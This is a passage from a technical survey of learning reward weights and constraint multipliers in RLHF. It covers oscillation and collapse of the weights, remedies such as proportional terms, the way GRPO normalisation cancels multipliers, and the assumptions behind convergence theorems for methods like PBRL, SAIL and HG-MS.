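In the model above, a score above the goal lowers w, which brings the score back down. The feedback is reversed if the outer learner raises the weight of whatever already scores well, as it does when it maximises V. This flips the sign of κ, and one solution for s is then greater than 1 however slowly the outer learner moves. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.025, the distance from the balance point doubles about every 34 steps. With κ a tenth as large, it doubles every 284 steps, so slowing the outer learner delays the collapse but doesn't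 prevent it.

An entropy bonus, which rewards even weights, prevents collapse only if it is strong enough. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the second derivative at w = 0.5 is 1.24 for V and −4 for the entropy of the weights. The bonus therefore needs a coefficient above 0.31 to keep the weights at 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.2, they settle at 0.91 and 0.09.

A minimum weight is simpler and keeps every objective in training. But if the feedback still pushes the weights towards extremes, they will settle at the minimum, and the developer's choice of minimum will determine the balance between objectives. Anchoring the weights to reference weights has a similar effect to an entropy bonus, but it works only if the reference stays fixed, which MEAL's does not.

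### Estimates that describe the old reward

PPO uses a value network to predict how much reward the policy will collect, and it calculates advantages relative to that prediction. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that changing the weights changes a policy's value even when the policy stays the same. If a policy averages 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, its weighted value is 0.55 with equal weights, but 0.40 with weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. After a switch from the first weighting to the second, a typical response scores 0.15 below the prediction, and training discourages it until the value network adjusts to the new weights.

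For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward weights. If each reward has its own value network, the networks' outputs can therefore be recombined as soon as the weights change, though each network still has to be updated as the policy changes. Alternatively, a single value network can take the weights as an input. The meta-gradient agents that learned their discount factor on Atari did badly without such an input. GRPO has no value network, so it avoids the problem of value estimates becoming outdated when the weights change.

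Optimisers with momentum also carry old information, because they average past gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a common choice, the weighted mean age of those gradients is nine steps. Moskovitz and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for the outer learner, because higher values kept the weights high for too long after the policy had met its target. They also found that early value estimates were too inaccurate to judge whether the policy was meeting its targets, so they used the rewards the policy collected instead.

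### Too few inner steps

In the linear model, the outer learner compares a score with a known goal, so any weights it settles on are correct. An outer learner that follows a gradient must instead estimate how the policy responds to the weights. If it bases that estimate on a short stretch of training, or on a Neumann series with few terms, it underestimates the policy's slow responses.

The weights can then converge smoothly to the wrong values, as they did with the one-step meta-gradient in the three-response example. Slowing the outer learner doesn't correct this, because it still follows the same biased gradient. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that truncating the Neumann series acts roughly like adding a constant to the curvature in every direction, and that different approximations can lead to vastly different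 outer solutions. Reducing this bias requires more inner steps or more terms of the series.

### When the route decides the destination

A large network can usually fit its inner objective in many ways, and the history of the objective weights influences which solution it finds. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0, and an inner learner minimises (w₁a + w₂b − 1)². If both weights are 0.5 throughout, gradient descent ends at a = 1, b = 1. If the weights are (1, 0) until training converges and then change to (0.5, 0.5), the parameters move first to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5). Both end points fit the equal-weights objective perfectly, but an outer objective that depends on b would take different values at them.

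Vicol and colleagues distinguish a cold start, which restarts inner training after every change in the outer variables, from a warm start, which continues from the current parameters. They illustrate this by compressing a two-class dataset into two artificial points. The inner learner fits a classifier to the points, and the outer learner moves the points so that the classifier does well on the original data, whose classes meet along a wavy boundary. With a cold start, the classifier learns the simplest boundary between the two points, whereas with a warm start the points can shape the boundary as they move, so the classifier can fit the wavy line even though two points can't specify it.

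*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) reviews this work and describes the effect of warm starts as overfitting and information leakage. Details of the outer data enter the inner model through the history of the outer variables, even when there are few of those variables.

Updating the weights during a single training run is a warm start, because the policy continues from what it learned under the earlier weights. The final weights therefore don't fully explain the policy, and another developer who trains with them from the beginning may get a different one. A KL penalty narrows the range of possible policies, but only if training gets close to the optimum. A developer can test for path dependence by retraining from the reference policy with the final weights held fixed. If the new policy is worse, the original policy depended on how the weights changed during training as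 well as on their final values.

### Constraint multipliers

The best-studied moving weights belong to constraints. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model scores harm. The problem is

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0

where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus a constant d that sets how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian method combines the two into

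L = J_R − λJ_C

The policy maximises L, and the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, minimises it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −J_C, so a gradient step of size η gives

λ_new = λ + ηJ_C

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations.

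Dai and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ to keep its size steady. The reward's weight is then 1/(1 + λ) and the cost's is λ/(1 + λ), so choosing λ is equivalent to choosing a pair of objective weights. They split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, which keeps its strength constant as λ changes. In the three-response example, the weights that bring harmlessness to 0.70 (0.22 and 0.78) correspond to λ ≈ 3.5.

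To keep λ positive, they update its logarithm:

ln λ_new = ln λ + ηλJ_C

The extra factor of λ, which comes from the chain rule, makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With η = 0.04, the value used in the later rounds, and a constant violation of 1, λ takes 24 updates to rise from 1 to above 10 but about 225 to rise from 0.1 to 1. After a long safe period, the policy could therefore become harmful well before the penalty returned. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images.

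### Why multipliers cycle

A multiplier keeps rising for as long as the policy breaks the limit, so it peaks just as the policy first complies. The policy then becomes overcautious, and the multiplier falls until the policy returns to the limit, when the penalty is too weak to keep it there. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this in a simulated robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The same pattern occurs in integral control, where a controller responds to the accumulated error instead of the current one.

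Their analysis, which builds on work from 1988, reduces the problem to a familiar equation. With one policy parameter x, a cost g(x) that should be zero, and continuous updates, differentiating the policy's equation of motion and substituting the multiplier's gives

x″ + Ax′ + ηg(x)g′(x) = 0

Here x′ and x″ are the parameter's speed and acceleration, and g′ is the slope of the cost. The parameter moves like a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, with a strength set by the multiplier's learning rate. A is the curvature of the policy's objective and acts as friction, so the swings die away only if the objective is curved enough.

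Without damping, even the simplest case never settles. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) considers one player that changes x to maximise xy while another changes y to minimise it. With steps of size a, x becomes x + ay and y becomes y − ax. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the solution at (0, 0) by 1 + a². With a = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 rounds, even without measurement error.

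The three-response example shows what this could mean for a language model. Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives response B, the refusal, when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.4, and always gives C, the safe compromise, when the weight is just above 0.4. C scores only 0.6 for harmlessness, so if average harmlessness must be at least 0.70, the multiplier pushes the weight back and forth across 0.4. If the policy refuses everything for a quarter of the run and gives the compromise for the rest, its average harmlessness is exactly 0.70, but each checkpoint either breaks the limit or refuses every request.

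*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a simulated robot that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, and it was often doing one or the other when training ended. The usual guarantees for such methods cover the average of all the policies from a run, whereas developers deploy the last one. Averaging the parameters of the policies' neural networks doesn't generally produce their average behaviour.

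### What happened in language models

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new human labels and adversarial prompts as they went. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The multiplier shrank when the policy met the limit, as intended, and the third round mostly improved helpfulness. Because the procedure also included new data and a stricter limit from the second round on, these results don't isolate the effect of the moving multiplier.

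In a more direct test, which used only the first round, Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used multipliers to stop the policy from exploiting flawed rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Raising either reward beyond a certain level made the replies worse by other measures of text quality. The multipliers steered both rewards to those levels while the policy stayed as close as possible to the original model. Over five runs, this method beat PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trials. It also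 held up better when they trained three times as long.

One version, All-PPO, did worse. It maximised the same two rewards that its constraints limited, so training always pushed the policy against the limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues attribute its poor result to instability, which they say is common with such "paradoxical" objectives. They bounded all their multipliers with a smooth function because noise and the changing reward made the raw updates unstable.

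### Damping the cycle

A proportional term makes the weight respond to the current error as well as the accumulated one. In the linear model, let w be the accumulated value plus k(g − p). The threshold for oscillation then rises from α/4 to

κ = α(1 + k)²/4

With k = 1, the outer learner can move four times as fast without causing oscillation. At that speed, with α = 0.1, errors shrink by 10 per cent per step instead of 5. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which responds to how quickly the cost is changing. Their controller damped the robot's oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

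The extra terms need tuning, and *CSPO* (2026) lists the additional settings as a drawback of this approach. *LOCU* (2026) tested the approach with several constraints at once and found relatively stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings, possibly because each multiplier changes the policy that the others respond to. A proportional term also passes any noise in the latest measurement directly into the weights.

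Optimistic updates predict the next gradient as twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the outer learner, this amounts to adding a small proportional term. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that making only one of the two players optimistic isn't always enough, so developers can't rely on correcting the multiplier alone. Li and colleagues adapt the idea to language models with a KL penalty, applying a predicted step and then a corrected one to both the policy and the multipliers.

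Other methods avoid moving both levels. Li and colleagues describe one-shot methods, which use the exponential formula for the best policy to find the multiplier before any training. This removes the cycle, but a real network may not reach the ideal policy the formula assumes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off while it generates text.

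In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty's coefficient is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For rewards of up to 1 and an excess of at most 0.01, this guarantee requires a coefficient of at least 100. In practice they use a moderate value without calculating R_max, so the proof may not cover their runs. They criticise multipliers for guaranteeing safety only on average over training. Their own guarantee covers a single policy, but only on average over its responses.

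### When the multiplier does not reach the policy

GRPO can stop the multiplier λ from affecting the policy. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images, with one limit on harmful help and another on refusing legitimate requests. For a harmful prompt, the base reward is 1 − h, where h is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty λh leaves 1 − (1 + λ)h. Differences between rewards therefore scale with 1 + λ, and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. In three runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without lowering harm, which was 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for GRPO without limits.

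When prompts have both a reward and a cost, the division distorts the balance between them. Suppose the two are uncorrelated and the cost varies a tenth as much as the reward within a group. Raising the cost's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 should make it dominate, but after the division the reward's effective weight is 0.74 and the cost's is 0.67. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that because all the terms share one divisor, changing one multiplier also alters the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. Like GDPO, the paper's method standardises each part separately before weighting it, which made the multipliers steadier in a grid world with dangerous tiles and a battery to keep charged. Standardising the parts separately changes the original objective, so the final multiplier no longer gives the exact value of a unit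 of cost in units of reward.

A multiplier can also respond correctly to a wrong measurement. Han shows that if a scorer overstates a rate by b, a settled multiplier holds the true rate at the limit minus b. If that rate is unreachable, the multiplier rises to its cap. If the scorer understates the rate by enough, the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

In Han's experiments, the scorer estimated that the policy refused 18 per cent of legitimate requests, when the true rate was about 2 per cent. The limit was 10 per cent, so the multiplier kept rising and pushed the policy to refuse less, even though it hardly refused at all. At 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 per step, the multiplier should have reached 3.2 after 80 steps, and in the run Han describes it reached 2.8.

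Correcting the scorer with labelled examples kept the refusal multiplier near zero. When each part was standardised separately, harmful help on held-out prompts fell from 7.6 to 4.8 per cent, while refusals on 100 legitimate test queries rose from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent. Both rates are averages over three runs. The harm multiplier appeared to settle, although 80 steps are too few to rule out slow oscillation.

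### Matching remedies to faults

The standard remedy for oscillation is time-scale separation, which in the linear model means keeping κ below α/4. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for multipliers have relied on this separation, but that it can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. A ratio of learning rates, such as MEAL's one to ten, doesn't show whether the separation is sufficient, because the two rates act on different quantities. Updating the weights once every three policy steps allows each update to be about three times as large, but the weights can't move any faster overall.

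Buffered updates, which average several measurements before changing the weights, reduce noise but increase the lag. In the linear model with α = 0.1, if the outer learner uses a moving average that gives each new measurement a weight of 0.3, the value of κ above which swings grow falls from 1 to about 0.27. MAESTRO's delayed updates did better than joint updates, but this may be because they used a different gradient.

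Shrinking the outer steps eventually brings κ below any threshold and averages out noise. If they shrink too quickly, the weights settle at the wrong values. The bounded-ratio theorem for dynamic reward weighting does not rule this out.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slower outer learner | Oscillation from lag, stale value estimates | Slow response; doesn't prevent collapse or correct a biased gradient |
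| Proportional term or optimistic updates | Oscillation | More settings and more sensitivity to noise |
| Buffered updates | Noisy measurements | Extra lag |
| Entropy bonus or minimum weight | Collapse to a corner | Its strength partly sets the balance |
| Anchoring to reference weights | Collapse and gradual drift | Copies any error in the reference |
| Shrinking outer steps | Noise and late oscillation | Can freeze the wrong weights |
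| More inner steps per outer update | Biased gradient | More computation |
| Separate value network for each reward | Stale value estimates | More memory |
| Standardising each reward before weighting | Multipliers that GRPO cancels or distorts | Changes the meaning of the weights |

### What to log

A final score can hide most of these problems. A useful log of a run would contain:

- every weight or multiplier and every separate reward at each outer update, plotted for single runs as well as averages. If a weight peaks a quarter of a cycle away from its reward, the outer learner is probably too fast.
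- the policy's response when the weights stay fixed for a while. If it covers half of the remaining distance in seven steps, α is about 0.09, and the linear model puts the safe limit for κ near 0.024.
- the smallest weight, the entropy of the weights, and how long any multiplier has spent at zero or at its cap. A multiplier that climbs steadily while its cost stays the same may not be reaching the policy.
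- each reward's contribution to the advantages after normalisation, which shows the balance the policy is actually training on.
- the scorer's average next to the true rate on a labelled sample. Han needed about 200 labels per question to reduce the bias to around 0.01.
- the error of the value estimates just after each change in the weights, if the algorithm uses a value network.
- the outer score on prompts that neither level has used, together with the KL divergence from the reference policy.
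- the full history of the weights and regular checkpoints, so that someone can retrain with the final weights held fixed and compare the two policies.

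## Which methods are proved to converge, and under what assumptions?

The linear model of a lagging policy, which gives a safe speed for the outer learner, describes the policy by a single number. Convergence theorems cover policies with many parameters, but they require assumptions that language models mostly don't satisfy, although toy problems can.

### What a convergence theorem guarantees

In this literature, convergence means that the hypergradient becomes small. A typical theorem bounds the number of samples needed to bring its squared length below some ε. At that point, no small change in the weights would improve the outer objective much, but the weights may still be bad. In the three-response example, an outer learner that maximises V has a zero gradient at w = 0.5, where V is lowest.

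How the developer represents the weights also matters. Some theorems let the outer variable take any value, so a developer who wants weights between 0 and 1 would write w = σ(x) and learn x. The gradient with respect to x is w(1 − w) times the slope in w, so it approaches zero as w approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the outer scores are again 0.2 for A (the dangerous instructions), 0.5 for B (the refusal) and 1 for C (the safe compromise), with β = 0.5. At w = 0.999, expected U is 0.45, well below the best value of 0.62, and the slope in w is −0.33. But the squared gradient with respect to x is about 10⁻⁷, small enough to pass almost any convergence test.

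### Why the standard theory does not apply

Most theorems about bi-level optimisation assume that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The loss then has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. A weaker assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, allows several minima but requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a positive constant times the gap between the current loss and its minimum value. The gradient is therefore large whenever the loss is far above its minimum.

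Policy training satisfies neither condition. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and gives the better one probability p = σ(θ). At p = 0.001, the expected reward is 0.999 below its maximum, but the gradient is p(1 − p), or about 0.001, and its square is about 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the shortfall to the squared gradient grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no constant bounds it for all p. A KL penalty doesn't fix this by itself, because its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p). The theorems therefore also need a lower limit on the policy's probabilities, or some other restriction.

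### Replacing optimality with a charge

The penalty reformulation avoids differentiating through training. Write J(π, w) for the inner objective of policy π under weights w. The best achievable value is V(w), so a policy is optimal exactly when V(w) − J(π, w) is zero. Instead of insisting on this, the reformulation charges for any shortfall:

maximise F(π) − λ · [V(w) − J(π, w)] over both w and π

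Here the penalty strength λ is fixed or scheduled rather than learned. For given weights, the best policy under this objective maximises J(π, w) + F(π)/λ, so the policy trains on the weighted reward plus a small term for the outer objective.

The slope with respect to the weights now needs two policies, the nudged one and the ordinary one that attains V(w). Each is optimal for its own objective, so by the envelope theorem only the direct effect of the weights counts. Since J is linear in the weights, that effect is an average reward:

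slope for w_k = λ · (nudged policy's average r_k − ordinary policy's average r_k)

The weight on a reward should rise if the nudged policy scores higher on that reward than the ordinary policy does. If F depends directly on the weights, the formula also includes the term ∂F/∂w_k. The formula contains no Hessian, and it also holds for networks that can't represent every distribution, provided both policies are the best their network can reach.

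In the three-response example at w = 0.5, the ordinary policy averages 0.538 on both rewards. With λ = 10, the nudged policy averages 0.532 for helpfulness and 0.550 for harmlessness. Increasing w shifts weight from harmlessness to helpfulness, so the slope with respect to w is 10 × (−0.006 − 0.012), or about −0.18.

| λ | Slope at w = 0.5 | Where w settles | Standard error of the slope with 1,000 responses per policy |
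|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.093 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 10 | −0.177 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 100 | −0.185 | 0.19 | 3.5 |
| Exact hypergradient | −0.186 | 0.19 | – |

A weak penalty gives the wrong weights, but a strong one multiplies the sampling noise. The covariance formula achieves a standard error of 0.05 with 64 responses. With λ = 10, the penalty method would need about 48,000 responses from each policy to match that.

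No moderate λ makes the answer exact. Near the optimum, the shortfall grows with the square of the policy's deviation, while the outer score improves in proportion to the deviation. A small enough deviation therefore gives a net gain at any finite λ, and the bias disappears only as λ goes to infinity.

In alignment, the nudged policy also requires an outer score for each response it samples, because it trains partly on F. This weakens the case for learning weights when human judgements are scarce, since a developer with that many scores could train on them directly.

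### Guarantees for a nearly trained policy

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, prove how large the penalty must be. If the outer score varies by at most C, a policy can gain at most C by falling short of optimal. The penalty is λ times the shortfall, so at the optimum of the penalised problem the shortfall is at most C/λ. The same argument justifies the fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

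The same paper also proposes a Bellman penalty, which measures how far the policy's choice in each situation is from the best one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. With a regulariser such as an entropy bonus, the penalty's strength needs to grow only with the square root of 1/tolerance. The two penalties are identical if a complete response counts as one action, so the choice between them makes no difference for most language-model training.

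The PBRL algorithm repeatedly trains a policy almost to the optimum for the current weights, estimates the gradient of the penalised objective, and takes one step in both the outer variables and the nudged policy. After K steps, the average squared gradient is at most a constant divided by the step size times K, plus the error left by the inner training. The step size must shrink as the penalty weight λ grows, so raising λ from 10 to 100 requires about ten times as many steps.

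Shen and colleagues keep the outer variables within a bounded set by moving them back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes them outside it. This suits objective weights and avoids the vanishing gradient of w = σ(x). But the theorem needs a nearly optimal policy at almost every outer step. With smooth rewards and a regulariser, finding one takes little compute in a small problem, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. For a language model, it would mean repeating most of a training run at almost every outer step.

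In experiments on randomly generated games with 100 states, the leader earned more reward with PBRL than when both players followed their own gradients. On Atari, with preferences in place of rewards, PBRL's final performance matched that of the standard preference pipeline on Seaquest and exceeded it on BeamRider and MsPacman. These experiments tested PBRL on learning reward functions and leader policies, not objective weights.

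### A single loop

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) removes the repeated inner training by updating both policies, a value estimate for each and the outer variables at every step. For objective weights, the outer update would sample one action from each policy and move w_k by a step size times λ times the difference between the two actions' scores on reward k.

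The proof involves five quantities that change at different speeds. The value estimates and policies change fastest and the weights most slowly, while λ rises and an entropy bonus in the inner objective shrinks. The bonus makes the best policy unique and ensures that a form of the PL condition holds. After a million steps on the published schedule, the policy's step size is a thousandth of its starting value, and the outer step size is about four millionths of its own. λ has grown eightfold, but the entropy bonus has only halved, and it would take 10²⁰ steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

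Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient down to ε grows as ε⁻³ if the entropy bonus stays fixed. If the bonus shrinks to zero, so that the algorithm solves the original problem without it, the number grows as ε⁻¹⁰. Halving the gradient's length therefore takes 64 times as many samples in the first case and about a million times as many in the second. Both results apply to the best point visited so far, but the algorithm does not identify which point that is.

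Their comparison of earlier work puts these rates in context. Here "nested" means that inner training runs nearly to completion before each outer step.

| Method | Inner problem | Loop | Second derivatives | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Regularised | Nested | Yes | Not derived |
| PBRL | Regularised | Nested | No | Not derived |
| HPGD | Regularised | Nested | No | ε⁻⁴ |
| SoBiRL | Regularised | Nested | No | ε⁻³·⁵ |
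| Zeng and colleagues, fixed bonus | Regularised | Single | No | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading bonus | Unregularised | Single | No | ε⁻¹⁰ |

A nested method that Gaur and colleagues analysed in 2025 also reaches ε⁻³, so the single loop doesn't improve on the best known rate for regularised problems. Its practical advantage is that it can keep improving for as long as it runs, while a nested method has to fix its target accuracy in advance to decide how long each inner run should be.

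The unregularised theorem is of little use for learning objective weights. Without a penalty, the best policy changes only at weights where two responses tie, as in the three-response example. If the outer objective depends only on the policy, it is constant between ties, so the hypergradient is already zero at almost any weights. At a tie, the fading bonus selects the most random of the optimal policies. At w = 0.6 this is an even mixture of A and C, whose harmlessness of 0.3 is halfway between the values on either side of the tie, 0.6 and 0.

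Developers of language models usually want a KL penalty, so the regularised theorem is the relevant one. A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward of β log π_ref, so it fits the theorem's form as long as the reference policy gives no response an extremely low probability.

The paper assumes that the Hessian of the inner objective is invertible at every setting of the policy's parameters, which is too strong even for toy problems. The algorithm's standard parameters violate this assumption because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the objective. Even without that redundancy, the assumption fails in the earlier example of a choice between two responses. There, the objective curves upwards when the better response is unlikely and downwards near the optimum, so its curvature is zero somewhere in between. The implicit formula needs an invertible Hessian only at the optimum,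 so a weaker assumption may be enough to repair the theorem.

### Grid worlds and happy tweets

In one of two experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the inner learner walked to a goal in a 10-by-10 grid, and the outer learner chose the goal's position. The outer objective favoured goals near the centre and policies that tended to move down and to the right. The single-loop algorithm reached a better outer score than its nested version, a method that estimated the gradient from nearby settings, and one that ignored the goal's effect on the policy. Fixed entropy bonuses, large or small, led to worse solutions than one that decreased over time. These results support the theory in a setting small enough to compute the outer score exactly.

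The second experiment trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets. The outer learner fitted a reward model to pairwise preferences, which came from a rule-based sentiment program instead of people. Both networks were four-layer transformers. The algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard preference training or alternating updates that ignored the indirect effect.

This experiment used an entropy bonus of zero for simplicity, so neither theorem covers it. It also involved training a complete reward model, and it measured success by sentiment, which doesn't show whether the hypergradient became small.

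### SAIL removes the inner level

When the outer learner chooses a complete reward function, a KL penalty allows a shortcut that isn't available for objective weights. SAIL (Ding et al., 2024) uses this shortcut. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) explains that SAIL starts from a bi-level problem like PARL's, in which the upper level fits a reward to comparisons of the trained policy's own responses.

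The exponential formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. In the three-response example, probabilities of 0.38 for C and 0.31 for A imply a reward gap of 0.5 × log(0.38/0.31), or 0.1, which is the gap that produced them. Substituting this expression for the gap into the upper level leaves only the policy to optimise, and the objective is the average DPO score, the same ℓ that MetaAPO computes for each pair. Both responses come from the current policy, whereas ordinary DPO takes them from a fixed dataset. There is no longer an inner optimum to track, but the policy still influences its own training data, which makes the objective awkward to optimise.

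*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for log-linear policies, whose response probabilities are proportional to exp(θ · features). Using such a policy corresponds roughly to training only a model's last layer. If β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174, the objective curves downwards in every direction, which makes its maximum easy to find.

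That region is too small to include a model that has learned a clear preference. The features have a length of at most 1, so within the region the implied reward gap between two responses is at most 0.35, and the predicted preference is no stronger than 59 to 41.

SAIL-RevKL subtracts γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) from the objective. This reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty, so it penalises the policy most for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy gives. With a large enough γ, the combined objective has a single maximum over the whole allowed range of parameters, and gradient steps find it to within an error of ε using a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than 1/ε.

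The printed threshold for γ falls as the allowed range grows, but the accompanying explanation implies that it should rise, so the formula probably contains a sign error. As printed, the bound on convergence speed shrinks only if the objective's largest curvature is less than about 1.6 times its smallest, though a standard argument would probably remove this restriction. Wu and colleagues can derive a limit on the largest curvature, but it is too large to give a useful rate, so they assume a smaller one. The added term also moves the maximum away from that of the original objective.

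In practice the extra penalty helped. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in a dataset.

| Model and dataset | DPO wins | SAIL wins | SAIL-RevKL wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, safety prompts | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, general instructions | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3 8B, general instructions | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama-3 8B, general instructions, last layer only | 0% | 5% | 13% |

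The percentages are whole numbers, consistent with 100 prompts each, so differences of a few points mean little. On Phi-3, SAIL lost only 25 per cent of comparisons because it tied so often, while SAIL-RevKL lost 30 per cent. The last-layer run matches the theory most closely, but even its gain might come from staying near the reference policy rather than from a better-shaped objective.

Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for plain SAIL, also with log-linear policies. The method reaches an approximately stationary point with about ε⁻² samples, but the point may not be a maximum. They are mainly concerned with a judge whose preferences are slightly wrong. If each preference probability may be off by up to ρ, the worst-case loss on a pair rises by exactly ρ times the size of the reward gap the policy implies. With an error of up to 0.05 and a gap of 2, the loss could rise by 0.1. Guarding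 against such a judge therefore means penalising large implied reward gaps.

### When training has many solutions

*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies inner problems whose many solutions form a smooth connected surface. It adopts the optimistic convention, which selects the inner solution that is best for the outer objective.

The hypergradient then exists as long as this best choice is unique, even if the inner problem has infinitely many solutions. For example, every point on a line minimises the earlier inner loss (w₁a + w₂b − 1)². If the outer objective selects the point with the smallest a² + b², weights of 0.5 each give a = b = 1, and this point moves smoothly as the weights change. The usual formula still works if a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse Hessian. The pseudoinverse inverts the curvature across the line of solutions and maps the flat direction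 along it to zero.

If two solutions tie for best, a small change in the weights can switch the choice from one to the other, which puts a kink in the outer objective. In one example, the inner solutions form a circle, and the best one for the outer objective is the leftmost or rightmost point, depending on the sign of a coefficient. The kink appears wherever that coefficient crosses zero. Even with a unique best solution, the gradient can change so abruptly that no useful step size exists, unless the outer objective curves upwards around that solution along the surface of inner solutions.

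HG-MS, the algorithm from Masiha and colleagues, draws N candidates near the surface of inner solutions, keeps the one with the best outer score and differentiates there. The proven bound on its computation is of order ε^(−42−8k), where k is the surface's dimension and ε is the length of the gradient, not its square. For a one-dimensional surface and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁵⁰, ignoring constant factors. Masiha and colleagues describe this bound as a worst-case existence guarantee, not an estimate of running time.

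The experiments on choosing training data use a variant that needs much less compute. The outer learner sets the proportions of several datasets, and the resulting model is evaluated by its validation loss. In the large-model tests, each candidate is the model after a single training step, so the method is closer to a one-step meta-gradient with a choice between candidates than to the algorithm in the theorem.

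With GPT-2 and a mixture of clean and corrupted data, HG-MS put 96 per cent of the weight on clean data, compared with 93 per cent for the same method with only one candidate. In a bilingual experiment, the test data was 60 per cent Chinese, but HG-MS gave Chinese data 51 per cent of the weight. ScaleBiO, an earlier penalty-based method, came closer at 62 per cent, but HG-MS had the lower test loss (2.298 against 2.371), so the best training proportions don't have to match those of the target.

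For mathematics, the outer learner weighted ten datasets. After learning the weights, every method trained a fresh model on the chosen mixture. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Equal weights | ScaleBiO | One candidate | HG-MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 66.2 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 60.0 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
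| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.2 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 92.6 |

All the learned mixtures beat equal weights here. The benefit of choosing between candidates ranges from about one point to more than 13, and with one random seed it's hard to tell how much of that variation is luck. On MATH, which has harder problems, HG-MS also came first with all four models, but with the three smaller ones it led ScaleBiO by only 0.3 to 2.1 points.

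The final step also departs from the optimistic assumption. The search scores each mixture by its best candidate, but the fresh training run may not reach a solution that good. A mixture that occasionally produces an excellent model could therefore score well in the search but yield a worse model in the final run.

### Several outer objectives at once

*A Tale of Two Problems* handles outer problems with several validation goals that aren't added together, when the inner loss is convex but may have many minima. It replaces the condition "the inner loss is at its minimum" with "the gradient of the inner loss is zero", and penalises the squared length of that gradient. The two conditions are equivalent for a convex loss but not for a neural network, where the gradient is also zero at maxima and saddle points. Differentiating this penalty requires Hessian–vector products, which the value penalty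 avoids.

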